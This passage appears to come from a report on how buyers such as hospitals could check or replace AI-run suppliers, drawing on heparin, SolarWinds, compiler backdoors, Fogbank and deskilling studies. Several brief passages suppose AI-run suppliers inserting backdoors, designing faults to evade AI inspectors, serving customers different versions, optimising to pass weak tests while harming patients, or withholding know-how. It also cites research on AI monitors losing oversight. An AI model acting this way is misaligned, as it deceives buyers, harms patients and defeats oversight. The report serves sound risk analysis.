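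In early January 2008, American health officials began receiving reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients. Within about two days, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspected heparin made by Baxter, which provided about half of the US supply. It later compared 21 dialysis centres that had reported reactions with 23 that had not, and found that the reactions were linked to Baxter's product. In March, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) identified the contaminant in the heparin as a chemically altered form of chondroitin sulfate, a cheap substance that people take for arthritis.

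The standard test for heparin measured how well a sample kept blood from clotting. It relied on the assumption that any impurity would dilute the heparin and weaken this effect, as Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues explain in *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (2019). The contaminant also prevented clotting, so the adulterated heparin passed. Heparin cost nearly 100 times as much to produce as the contaminant, according to Pew's *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012). The FDA believed that someone had added the contaminant to make money. A later chemical analysis, *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, concluded that such contaminants were added deliberately during the first steps of production. The FDA never found where the contamination started.

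Millions of American patients probably received contaminated heparin, according to *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery* (Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2014). PBS (2008) reported an FDA count of 81 related deaths, while Devlin and colleagues put the toll at over 100 in North America. Nobody knows exactly how many patients the contaminant killed, because only 13 of the 94 death reports GAO reviewed gave the heparin's batch number, and many of the patients had already been very ill. Chinese officials disputed that the contaminant was to blame. The overall pattern is much clearer than any single case, since reported reactions rose from 13 in February 2007 to 176 in February 2008, then fell to 7 a year later, after the recalls.

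Even after the problem was found, the FDA asked Baxter in early February to postpone a wider recall until the agency was sure that the other large manufacturer could supply the country. The recall began only on February 29. A hospital that discovers a defect in a drug will similarly struggle to stop using the drug if it has no other source.

American standards now require tests that identify the molecules in a sample as well as a test of its effect on clotting. The FDA also increased its inspections. It had not visited any Chinese heparin firms in the 20 months before the crisis, but it made 14 inspections in China in the next 25. Two middlemen refused a full inspection, and one would not let inspectors walk through its laboratory or see its records. The FDA took no action against either. Devlin and colleagues warn that the new laboratory tests mostly look for the 2008 contaminant and might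 miss a different one.

### The SolarWinds update

The software company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their computer networks. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) describes how Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company and, from February 2020, hid its own code in Orion updates. Security specialists call this a supply-chain compromise, meaning that someone tampers with a product before it reaches the buyer.

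SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* says the intruders altered the program during the build, the automated process that turns the source code programmers write into a finished product. They did not change the source code itself. SolarWinds then digitally signed the update and released it as usual. A customer who checked the signature would have learned, correctly, that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it on the way.

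Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version of SolarWinds' software. The company estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them, while The Washington Times (2021) reports nine federal agencies and 100 companies. Most customers therefore had a compromised product but saw no harm that would have alerted them to it. One of the victims, the security company FireEye, detected an intruder in its systems in November 2020, about eight months after the first affected release. The US government had not detected the operation before then. According to SC Media, the GAO warned that customers could not be certain they were safe even after removing the affected versions, because the intruders might have left other ways in.

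SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own login credentials, and compares the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three to escape notice.

The government chose to rely more on suppliers' promises. After a presidential order in 2021, federal agencies had to obtain a statement from software producers that they followed secure practices. *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) describes this as a self-attestation. The White House budget office ended the requirement in January 2026. Its director, Vought (2026), called the process "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* and left each agency to decide what assurance it needed. Lipner replied for an industry group, in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security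 Attestation*, that the statement had not been especially burdensome. But the statement could cover only what a supplier knew, and SolarWinds had not known that its updates contained hidden code.

### Why reading the source code is not enough

Reading the source code of everything it installs would not fully protect a buyer. It would not have exposed the SolarWinds intrusion, and Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) had already shown a more basic problem. Computers run machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source code, so anyone who relies on the source code also relies on the compiler.

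Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use the old version to compile the new one. As a result, a compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source code. In Thompson's example, a programmer wants the compiler to recognize "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The programmer has to put the number in the source code once. After that the compiled program contains it, and the programmer can replace the number in the source code with "\v". Every later version gets the number from the compiled version before it.

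A hidden fault can survive in the same way. Thompson changed a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that only he knew. Whenever it compiled a new version of the compiler, it added both changes to that version. Thompson could then delete the changes from the source code. Other programmers could read the source code of both programs, find nothing wrong, compile them themselves, and still end up with a login program that accepted his password.

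Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," and added that the same trick would work in other tools and in a computer's hardware. Taken literally, this would rule out checking any software, since nobody makes all of their own tools.

### Comparing independent copies

Programmers later solved part of the problem by comparing copies that different people had built. If a build is reproducible, anyone who follows the same instructions with the same source code gets a program that is identical to the last bit. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the method, explains that outsiders can then agree on whether someone has tampered with a build. An independent rebuild of Orion would have differed from the version that SolarWinds released.

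Debian, a free operating system, has made this a general rule. In May 2026 its release team began to block new packages that others could not reproduce, although Gevers (2026) said in *bits from the release team* that there would be exceptions. Commercial software is further behind. Cybersecurity Dive reported that closed software would take longer to adopt the method, because outsiders can't rebuild a program without its source code. A hospital could still require its supplier to show the code to an independent firm that would rebuild each update.

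Reproducible builds don't solve Thompson's problem, because everyone who rebuilds a program with the same corrupted compiler gets the same corrupted result. David Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed using a second, unrelated compiler to check a suspect compiler whose source code the inspector has.

1. The inspector uses A to compile A's source code, and confirms that the result is an exact copy of A.
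2. The inspector compiles the same source code with an unrelated compiler, B. The resulting program has different machine code from A, but it should do the same job.
3. The inspector uses this new program to compile A's source code again, and compares the result with A.

If A has no hidden change, the two match exactly, because two programs that do the same job translate the same text in the same way. They differ if A contains a hidden change that B lacks. B can have other faults as long as it lacks the particular change hidden in A, so an attacker would need to corrupt both compilers in matching ways to escape detection. Wheeler demonstrated the method on three compilers, including the widely used GCC, and backed it with a formal proof.

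In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a discussion on a programmers' mailing list, the security researcher Gadi Evron (2009) objected that the chain of trust continues beyond the compiler, so people eventually have to take something on faith. Wheeler answered that an inspector could treat other components as part of the compiler and test them too. That makes the test harder to arrange, because B would also need different versions of those components.

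These methods show that a program matches its source code, but not that the source code is harmless. An AI-run developer would write that code itself, and if it added a backdoor, every rebuild would include it. An AI model has no source code that explains its behaviour, so rebuilding would not settle the D.C. Circuit's worry about altered versions of Claude.

### When checking is cheaper than producing

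Mathematicians can now check some very difficult work almost without trusting whoever did it. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, takes more than 100 pages. An expert checking an earlier version found a serious gap, which Wiles and a former student, Richard Taylor, took about a year to repair.

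A computer can do this checking if the author, whether a person or an AI system, writes out every step in a formal language. A small program called a proof checker then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a false step fails even if the author was dishonest. People still have to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. They can also run the proof through a second checker written by someone else, much as Wheeler used a second compiler.

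The method can also settle cases that human checkers cannot. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. After several years the journal's referees were 99 percent certain that the proof was correct, but they could not check all the computer calculations behind it. Hales then led a team that spent more than a decade writing a version for proof checkers, finishing in 2014.

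A hospital could use the same technique. The developer of an infusion pump's software might supply a proof that the pump can never exceed the dose a nurse has set, and the hospital could check it with little effort. Until recently such proofs took so much expert work that few buyers could ask for them, but AI should make them much more common. However, a proof covers only the stated property. The pump might still stop without warning or send patients' records to a stranger, unless the hospital had thought to ask for proofs about those things too. The proof also covers only the software, so it can't rule out a faulty valve.

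A hospital can quickly confirm that a delivery schedule will bring blood before each operation. Confirming that no cheaper schedule exists is much harder, and for a large fleet it may take as much work as drawing up the schedule.

Some drugs are difficult to check because nobody can fully describe what they should contain. Heparin is a mixture of chains that vary from one animal to another, and Devlin and colleagues say there is no way to read their full sequence. A laboratory can establish that a sample closely resembles good heparin, but it has no complete description to compare the sample with. Fondaparinux, a synthetic drug based on a short active segment of heparin, is easier to check because its structure is known. Slow side effects are harder to check for than a drug's contents, because the hospital would need to follow many patients for years, just as the manufacturer would.

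Long-term plans are perhaps the hardest to check. Suppose an AI-run power company presents a 20-year plan for supplying the hospital. The hospital's engineers can check the arithmetic, but to judge the assumptions about weather, fuel and demand, they would have to make their own forecasts, which is most of the work of planning. The only complete test is to follow the plan for 20 years, and by then the company will have built its power stations. Even if the supply proves reliable, nobody will know whether a plan the hospital rejected would have cost half as much.

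### How much testing is enough?

Buyers rarely need to test everything, because the risk of getting caught can keep a supplier honest. Cheating on a batch doesn't pay if:

chance of a test × chance that the test finds the fault × loss if caught > saving from cheating

Suppose a manufacturer could save $20,000 by adulterating a batch, but would lose $1 million in business if the hospital found out. With a perfect test, the hospital needs to check only slightly more than 2 percent of batches to make adulteration unprofitable. If the test detects the fault only one time in ten, the hospital needs to check over 20 percent. If the test can't detect the fault at all, as in 2008, even checking every batch won't deter the manufacturer.

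The manufacturer's loss from being caught also depends on whether the hospital can switch suppliers. If it can't, the manufacturer might only pay a $100,000 fine, and the hospital would then have to check over 20 percent of batches even with a perfect test.

An AI-run manufacturer could also defeat a weak test without trying to deceive anyone. If its owners tell it to find the cheapest process that passes, and it can try thousands of variations, it may choose one whose product passes the test but harms patients. This is an inference, but the more thoroughly a supplier can search for savings, the more closely a test has to match what the buyer wants.

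### Could AI inspect AI?

AI would make some kinds of inspection much cheaper. If a careful programmer reviews 200 lines of code an hour, an update of 100,000 lines takes 500 hours, which few hospitals could pay for every month. An AI system could read the update in far less time, and could also compare every delivery record with every invoice. Hospitals would still need laboratory tests and factory visits, and a supplier could refuse to cooperate, as the Chinese middlemen did. The hospital would do best to secure access to samples, records and code in its first contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

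An inspector also needs to be independent of the supplier. During the heparin crisis the FDA urgently needed experts, and some of those who helped had ties to heparin firms. One was affiliated with a company awaiting FDA approval of its own heparin product. GAO did not find that this had distorted the results, but it criticized the FDA for having no process for managing that risk. An AI inspector might have a similar conflict if its developer also built the model that runs the manufacturer, since the developer could lose customers over a bad report. The hospital could choose a competitor's model to do the inspection instead.

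Inspectors with separate owners can still miss the same problems. In 2008, ten unconnected laboratories could all have passed the same contaminated heparin if they had used the standard clotting test. AI models from rival companies are trained on much of the same text, so they may also make the same mistakes about what a safe product looks like. A hospital may therefore gain more from a second method than from a second inspector. The newer heparin tests measure different properties of the drug, so one can detect contamination that another misses.

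The hospital can test its AI inspector by secretly adding known faults to some old software. If the AI finds 18 of 20, the hospital has reason to expect it to find around 90 percent of similar faults. The hospital learns much less about how well the AI finds unfamiliar faults, or faults that an AI-run developer has designed to get past an AI reader.

AI developers already routinely use one AI system to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published in December 2026 by UK AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI agents are weakening. A hospital buying from an AI-run supplier would be worse placed than a developer, because it would normally see only the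 product and not what the supplier's AI did to make it.

False alarms add to the work of checking. Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 updates a year, of which two contain hidden faults. If the inspector catches both but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, the hospital has 22 suspicious updates, 20 of them harmless. It can't reject them all, because updates also repair known weaknesses. Someone has to investigate each one, which assumes there are still people with the expertise to do it.

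Hospitals could share the work of inspection, since a fault that one finds usually endangers the rest. FireEye's discovery helped thousands of other SolarWinds customers who had noticed nothing. If a thorough inspection cost $1 million a year, 500 hospitals could split it for $2,000 each. But they would all be exposed to any fault the inspector missed, so they should pay for at least two inspectors that use different methods. Each hospital would also have to confirm that it had received the same version as the others, because an AI-run supplier could easily make a separate one for every customer.

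## Can lost production know-how be recovered?

If a hospital's drug supplier becomes untrustworthy or leaves the market, people may have to start making the drug themselves again. The formula and patents would still be in a library, perhaps with the plans of a factory that closed years ago. Engineers who have restarted abandoned production have often found that such documents aren't enough, because the old factory relied on things nobody had written down.

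### What drawings and patents leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and that documents don't fully capture. An experienced worker may know from the feel of a powder that it will make crumbly tablets, but be unable to say how. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists of technology Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy, and tacit knowledge as what nobody has put into that form and perhaps nobody could.

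In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. Published articles described the design, but every laboratory that got the laser working had been in contact with people who had already built one.

A patent only has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, so it leaves out whatever a skilled person would already know. During the First World War the United States seized German dye patents, and American companies later got licences to use them. DuPont still had so much trouble making good dyes that in 1920 it recruited chemists from Bayer, in Germany. If an industry has closed everywhere, nobody may be left with the skills needed to use its patents.

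### Could nuclear weapons be "uninvented"?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons would be uninvented, in an important though qualified sense, if design stopped and no new generation of designers learned from the old one. A country that wanted the weapons back would partly have to reinvent them. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the history of the weapons and the recollections of designers to dispute the common view that the world can't get rid of nuclear weapons for good because nobody can uninvent them.

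The wartime physicists underestimated how much practical skill a bomb would take. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work the physicists had not foreseen.

Later programmes were also slow, even with good information. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviets didn't test their own until four years after the war. The delay is limited evidence that they lacked skill, because they also had to build a reactor and produce the plutonium, and a shortage of material alone could have held them up.

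An American experiment offers limited evidence for the opposite view. From 1964 to 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory had a few young physicists with no weapons experience try to design a bomb from public sources. Experts judged that their design would work. But the physicists worked on paper, and specialists told them how their proposed experiments would have turned out. They never had to cast explosives or machine plutonium, which is where much of the tacit knowledge would be.

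Unlike the first designers, a country that tried again would also know that the weapon was possible, and it would have far better computers. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme for good, along with the loss of its materials and institutions. Losing know-how seems to slow a determined state without stopping it. That is discouraging for disarmament, but it offers some hope that the know-how to make a hospital's supplies could also be recovered, provided the hospital can survive the delay.

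### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making it around 1989 and later dismantled its Fogbank facilities, except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

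GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the NNSA had kept few records of the process, and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The NNSA recognized the danger from the start and made a sensible plan to finish a new factory two years before it needed the material, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute that was easier to make.

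The NNSA carried out little of this on time. The factory opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules, and the delay halved the time planned for relearning the process. The NNSA moved money from the pilot plant to other warheads. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident that, having made Fogbank before, it could do so again. The agency's review of an earlier warhead had warned that this assumption was often wrong.

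In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, which delayed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay.

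The cause was that the modern process, which staff had reconstructed from historical records, produced a purer material than the old one, according to a Los Alamos article described in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The warhead needed the impurity because it slightly changed the material's structure, and a later stage of production relied on that change, although nobody had ever documented or tested for it. Once the engineers understood this, they added the impurity in a separate step and measured it.

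Interviewing the retired workers might not have helped, since they hadn't known about the impurity either and had run into similar failures without finding the cause. The old process worked because of how Y-12 happened to purify an ingredient, and would have kept working as long as nobody improved the purification. A drug factory could likewise depend on an unnoticed property of its water or of a supplier's raw material.

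The NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it described the trouble as normal for any new factory making a complex material, but conceded that losing experienced staff had made it harder. GAO also put much of the blame on management, and noted that the one-year delay in opening the factory almost exactly matched the warhead's delay. Lost knowledge caused the problem, but with another year to experiment, the engineers might have solved it before the deadline.

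Fogbank is also an example of a successful restart. The NNSA had been producing the material since spring 2008 and described the new version as at least as good as the original. The $69 million was only about 2 percent of what the agency then expected to spend on the W76 programme. But the Navy could keep its old warheads in service for another year by replacing worn parts, whereas a hospital without an anaesthetic couldn't postpone surgery for that long.

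Better computer models had also made the old recipe less important. In 2000, they were not good enough to show that a substitute would work as well as Fogbank. By 2007 they had improved enough for the NNSA to develop one, and the agency planned to certify it by the end of 2009. AI could greatly speed up this kind of work. A country that has forgotten how to make a drug might do better to look for a substitute it can make, although it would still have to wait for trials in patients.

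### How quickly does a factory forget?

Factories usually need less labour per unit as they gain experience, which economists call learning by doing. A common rule of thumb in aircraft manufacturing is that the labour per plane falls by about 20 percent each time the total number of planes built doubles. The rule assumes that experience never fades.

The economist Lanier Benkard tested that assumption in a 2000 article, *Learning and Forgetting*, using Lockheed's records for the L-1011, a wide-bodied airliner. The labour needed for each plane fell at first, as expected. Then orders slumped in the mid-1970s, Lockheed cut production, and the labour per plane rose again. Benkard could explain this pattern by supposing that the company lost about 4 percent of its experience each month:

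experience next month = 96% of this month's experience + planes built this month

A company that stopped production for a year would keep about 61 percent of its experience. If it began with the experience of building 100 planes, it would have to build roughly 40 more to regain what it lost.

The table combines this estimate with the 20 percent rule, and compares it with a slower rate of forgetting.

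| Length of pause | Extra labour per unit if 4% fades each month | Extra labour per unit if 1% fades each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17% | 4% |
| 2 years | 37% | 8% |
| 5 years | 120% | 21% |

A batch of a drug that took $100,000 of labour before a one-year pause would take $117,000 afterwards at Benkard's rate, or $104,000 at the slower rate. The extra cost would shrink as workers regained experience.

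Other economists think Benkard overestimated forgetting. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. When a factory increases production after a slump, it often runs short of parts. Airlines may also demand parts from unfinished planes to repair the ones they are flying. Both problems raise costs even if nobody has forgotten anything. Once the three economists allowed for these problems and for strikes, forgetting seemed to matter much less. However, they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages, so they used an indirect measure.

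They also looked at strikes. Costs rose slightly around the strikes and soon returned to normal, both for the L-1011 and for McDonnell Douglas's MD-80. But managers kept working during the strikes, and the workers came back afterwards. The result is therefore encouraging for a factory that pauses and keeps its staff, but it is little evidence of what would happen at one that has dismissed them.

Estimates of how fast American shipyards lost know-how in the Second World War have changed even more. Linda Argote and colleagues calculated in 1990 that only about 3 percent of a yard's knowledge would survive a year without production. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), the economist Peter Thompson used records from the National Archives and found that the yards lost knowledge much more slowly.

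All these studies measure how much more labour a working factory needs after a slowdown. They can't be used to predict what happens after 20 years, when the machines and suppliers have gone too. Their formulas also don't cover a problem like Fogbank's, where the factory used plenty of labour but the product was unusable.

### Missiles and reactors

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States sent Ukraine large numbers of Stinger shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. The Pentagon had not bought new ones for about 18 years, although their maker, Raytheon, was still producing a few for a foreign customer. In May 2022 the US Army ordered about $625 million worth. Some of the electronic parts were no longer on the market, so Raytheon had to redesign components. A Raytheon executive, Wes Kremer, said in June 2023 that the company had brought back retired employees in their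 seventies to teach new workers how to build the missile. Raytheon did not expect to deliver the order until 2026.

Raytheon was lucky that its retirees were alive and willing to help, and that it had kept its old test equipment in warehouses. The Stinger is therefore a fairly easy case, but recovery was still expected to take about four years.

EDF, the French state power company, began building a reactor at Flamanville in 2007, about 16 years after work had started on the country's previous one. EDF expected to finish in 2012 for €3.3 billion. The reactor first supplied electricity in December 2024, and EDF put the cost at €13.2 billion, before interest and in 2015 prices. In an official review, the former car executive Jean-Martin Folz blamed a loss of skills across the industry, particularly in welding. He also blamed an unrealistic budget and a design that was unfinished when construction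 began, so the skills gap can't explain the whole overrun.

Good records can make a restart easier. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made thousands of plutonium pits, which are the cores of nuclear weapons, and documented each process in detail before it closed. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), which now makes pits, still uses those records. Records can't replace practice, but they save engineers from having to rediscover everything the way the Fogbank team had to rediscover the impurity.

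A hospital group that wanted to make its own anaesthetic would probably face some mix of these problems. It would help a great deal if a similar factory were still running somewhere, even a small one. The same is true of rare earth magnets, which a few plants outside China still make.

### Does using AI weaken people's skills?

People can lose skills even while their workplace stays open if AI does the part of the job that kept them in practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

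In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish clinics that had begun using AI in some colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 22.4 percent of 648 patients, or 60 fewer per 1,000. The drop was still clear after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors.

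The doctors may have searched less carefully because they had grown used to the AI pointing out growths. But the study was observational, and other things could have changed. The clinics carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have been busier, or the additional patients may have had fewer growths.

The results with AI make the cause harder to identify. In the second period, doctors using AI found growths in 25.3 percent of patients, still lower than the rate without AI a few months earlier. Their skills may have declined, with AI making up for only half of the loss, or something unrelated to skill may have lowered the rate for everyone. It would also be surprising if doctors with so much experience lost a fifth of their ability to find growths in three months. The study is a good reason to monitor how well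 doctors perform without AI, but it can't establish how much skill they lose.

Randomized experiments can rule out a change in patients or workload as the cause. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey and gave some of them AI help while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than students without one. When they later took an exam without it, they did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic found something similar in 2026 with 52 programmers learning a new software library. Those who used AI averaged 50 percent on a test afterwards, and those who didn't averaged 67 percent.

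These experiments measured what beginners failed to learn, not what experts forgot. Failure to learn may be the more serious problem for human-run organizations, because experienced pharmacists who rely on AI might recover their skills with some practice, but people who never learned the job would have no skills to recover. The experiments were short, though, and students and programmers who used AI for years might eventually learn in other ways.

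### Could AI teach the skills back?

The most hopeful reply is that AI could record how experts work and later teach their skills to anyone who needed them. The Turkish study gives this some support. A second group of students used a chatbot that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of answers. Compared with students who had never used AI, they did 127 percent better on practice problems and about as well on the exam, so this chatbot avoided nearly all the harm but didn't make students better at mathematics. In a trial at Harvard, by contrast, physics students learned about twice as much from a carefully designed AI tutor as from a class.

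Los Alamos has been trying to preserve its weapons expertise. Its AI tool, Terrier, searches more than two million documents, which the laboratory estimates would have taken one person about 2,000 years to catalogue. A separate team has recorded more than 100 videos of experts, many of them close to retirement, explaining their work and decisions. New staff on one warhead programme receive an organized set of materials that saves each of them an estimated 55 hours of searching.

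But the laboratory reports that a new weapons physicist still takes 5 to 10 years to become truly productive. Some new physicists spend up to 20 hours a week on a course for three years. Trinity Overmyer, who leads the team that makes the videos, says "knowledge is in people". The tools are new and may eventually shorten training. So far, they have mostly made explicit knowledge faster to find, and people still need years of practice to acquire the rest.

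AI might record more about a production process than human experts could explain. Cameras and sensors could log every temperature, movement and impurity in a drug factory, and an AI system could search the logs for differences between good and bad batches. Such a system might have found Fogbank's missing ingredient in days if anyone had measured that ingredient during the original production. People learning the process would still need a factory to practise in and materials they could spoil while learning.

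DuPont could hire Bayer's chemists, and Raytheon could call its retirees, but an AI-run drug manufacturer might have no former workers for anyone to hire. Its know-how would be in its models and production logs.

In principle, this know-how would be much easier to transfer than a person's. A hospital group with a copy of the model, the logs and a similar factory might be able to start production without spending years training people. It would no longer depend on the manufacturer, but people still wouldn't know how to make the drug. The group would need to secure the right to the copy before any dispute, because a manufacturer in a dispute would have little reason to hand it over.

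Suppose instead that the hospitals ask the manufacturer to teach their staff. Each lesson would make the hospitals better able to manage without the manufacturer, which would weaken its leverage. It could refuse, charge a great deal, or teach a method it had already abandoned. It could also leave out a small detail, like the one accidentally missing from the Fogbank records, and the staff might not notice until they tried to make the drug without help. This is an inference about incentives, and a manufacturer that expected to be paid well for teaching might do it properly.

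The hospitals could protect themselves by paying only after their own staff had made several good batches with the manufacturer's systems disconnected and an independent laboratory had tested the results. They could also learn from a competitor's AI, which would have less reason to hold anything back but might not know the details of this process. They would have to repeat the training and testing whenever the manufacturer changed its methods, which an AI-run firm might do every week. Staff trained on last year's process could still make that version of the drug, as long as someone kept supplying the ingredients and machines.

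## How does the cost of self-reliance grow as outside suppliers improve?

A hospital group that relearned how to make its own anaesthetic would still have to pay to make it every year, and would make it less efficiently than its former supplier. Economists' best-known estimates of what countries lose through autarky, or complete self-reliance, are under a tenth of national income. But the foreign producers in those cases were probably only a few times more productive than domestic ones, whereas AI-run suppliers might one day be ten or a hundred times more productive.

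### What closing the border has cost

In 1807 Britain and France were at war, and both were seizing American ships. President Thomas Jefferson asked Congress for an embargo, and from that December until March 1809 no American ship could legally sail to a foreign port. Exports of American goods fell from $49 million in 1807 to $9 million in 1808. Prices of imported goods rose by about a third, while prices of the main export crops, which farmers could no longer sell abroad, fell 27 percent.

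Douglas Irwin's *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (2005) uses these prices to estimate the loss. At embargo prices, a year's imports from before the embargo were worth about $113 million and the goods and shipping services that had paid for them were worth $66 million, so giving up the exchange cost the country $47 million. Irwin subtracts about $14 million from this, mainly because some taxed imports still arrived and people switched to things they could make at home. The remaining $33 million was 4.9 percent of gross national product, with a plausible range of 4.2 to 5.5 percent. Irwin's 2001 working paper of the same title had put the loss at about 8 percent.

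For more than 200 years, Japan's rulers allowed almost no foreign trade beyond one Dutch ship a year and a few Chinese junks, until Western powers forced the country open in 1859. Since the 1780s, new machinery abroad had cut the real price of cotton cloth and yarn by three-quarters and that of iron by three-fifths, while the Japanese still spun cotton by hand. These price cuts suggest that foreign producers had become roughly four times as efficient at making cotton goods and two and a half times as efficient at making iron.

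Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, took the goods that Japan traded after opening to foreign trade, scaled the amounts back to allow for growth, and valued them at Japanese prices from 1851 to 1853. At those prices, the imports were worth more than the exports that paid for them, by at most 8 to 9 percent of GDP. This is an upper limit because it ignores any rise in the cost of silk and tea as Japan produced more for export. The estimate also leaves out gains from the foreign machinery and methods that Japan adopted later, which probably mattered more.

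No modern rich country has tried anything similar, so Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018), in *The US Gains from Trade*, estimated indirectly what the United States would lose without imports. They used the method economists use to value a new product, such as a breakfast cereal. Economists estimate how quickly customers would abandon the product as its price rose, then add up what those customers would have paid to keep it. For all American imports together, the estimated loss is between 2 and 8 percent of GDP.

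### The standard formula

The lower end of that range comes from a formula that holds in many common models of trade:

loss from autarky = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of the country's spending that goes to domestic goods. The trade elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which spending on imports falls, relative to spending on domestic goods, when imports become 1 percent more expensive to obtain. In 2014 about 92 percent of American spending went to domestic goods, and the median published estimate of ε is 5, so the United States would lose 1 − 0.92^(1/5), or 1.7 percent. Belgium spends more than 30 percent on imports and would lose 7.7 percent.

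The loss is small because Americans import little and, with an elasticity of 5, could replace most of it with something nearly as good. With an elasticity of 2, the loss would be 4.1 percent. *Estimating the welfare costs of autarky* (Esposito, 2020) applied the same approach to Jefferson's embargo, during which the share of spending on domestic goods rose from 83 to 91 percent, and found a loss of 3.6 percent. If imports had stopped completely, Esposito's elasticity would imply a loss of about 7 percent.

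ε is much harder to know than λ. Economists usually estimate ε from differences in tariffs and freight costs, which provide little evidence of what people would do if an import disappeared. NBER's *How Large Are the U.S. Economy's Gains from Trade?* (2018), a summary of the American study, contrasts wheat, which grows in the United States as well as elsewhere, with minerals mined only abroad, but a single elasticity has to cover both.

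Averaging such different goods can hide most of the loss. Suppose a country divides its spending equally between two industries and imports 10 percent of what it uses in each. One has an elasticity of 9.5 and the other 0.5, so the average is 5, and the formula gives a loss of 2.1 percent. Using each industry's own elasticity instead gives a loss of 10.5 percent, nearly all of it from the industry whose imports are hard to replace.

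Ossa (2012), in *Why Trade Matters After All*, made this correction for the world's 50 largest economies, using 252 industries. With a single elasticity for all industries, trade raised a typical country's estimated income by about 17 percent compared with autarky. With a separate elasticity for each industry, the gain was 56 percent, so giving up trade would cut the country's income by 36 percent. Fally and Sayre (2018), in *Commodity Trade Matters*, made a similar correction for metals, fuels and crops, which are a small part of most firms' costs but are hard to replace. They estimated gains from trade at about twice the standard figure for the United States and three times the standard figure for the median country.

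The upper end of the American range also comes from more detailed models. For 2008, a model with one industry gives 1.8 percent, one with many industries gives 4.4 percent, and one that also allows for firms buying inputs from each other gives 8.3 percent.

### Suppliers ten or a hundred times better

The productivity gap, A, is the output an outside supplier gets from a given set of resources divided by what the buyer would get from them. If the supplier passes its whole advantage on to customers, a hospital that makes an input itself pays A times the supplier's price. Let s be the share of the hospital's costs that goes to outside inputs. How much self-reliance raises the hospital's total costs depends on A, s and how easily it can replace those inputs with something else.

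If the hospital needs its inputs in fixed proportions, the part of its budget that never went to outside suppliers stays the same, and the rest grows A-fold:

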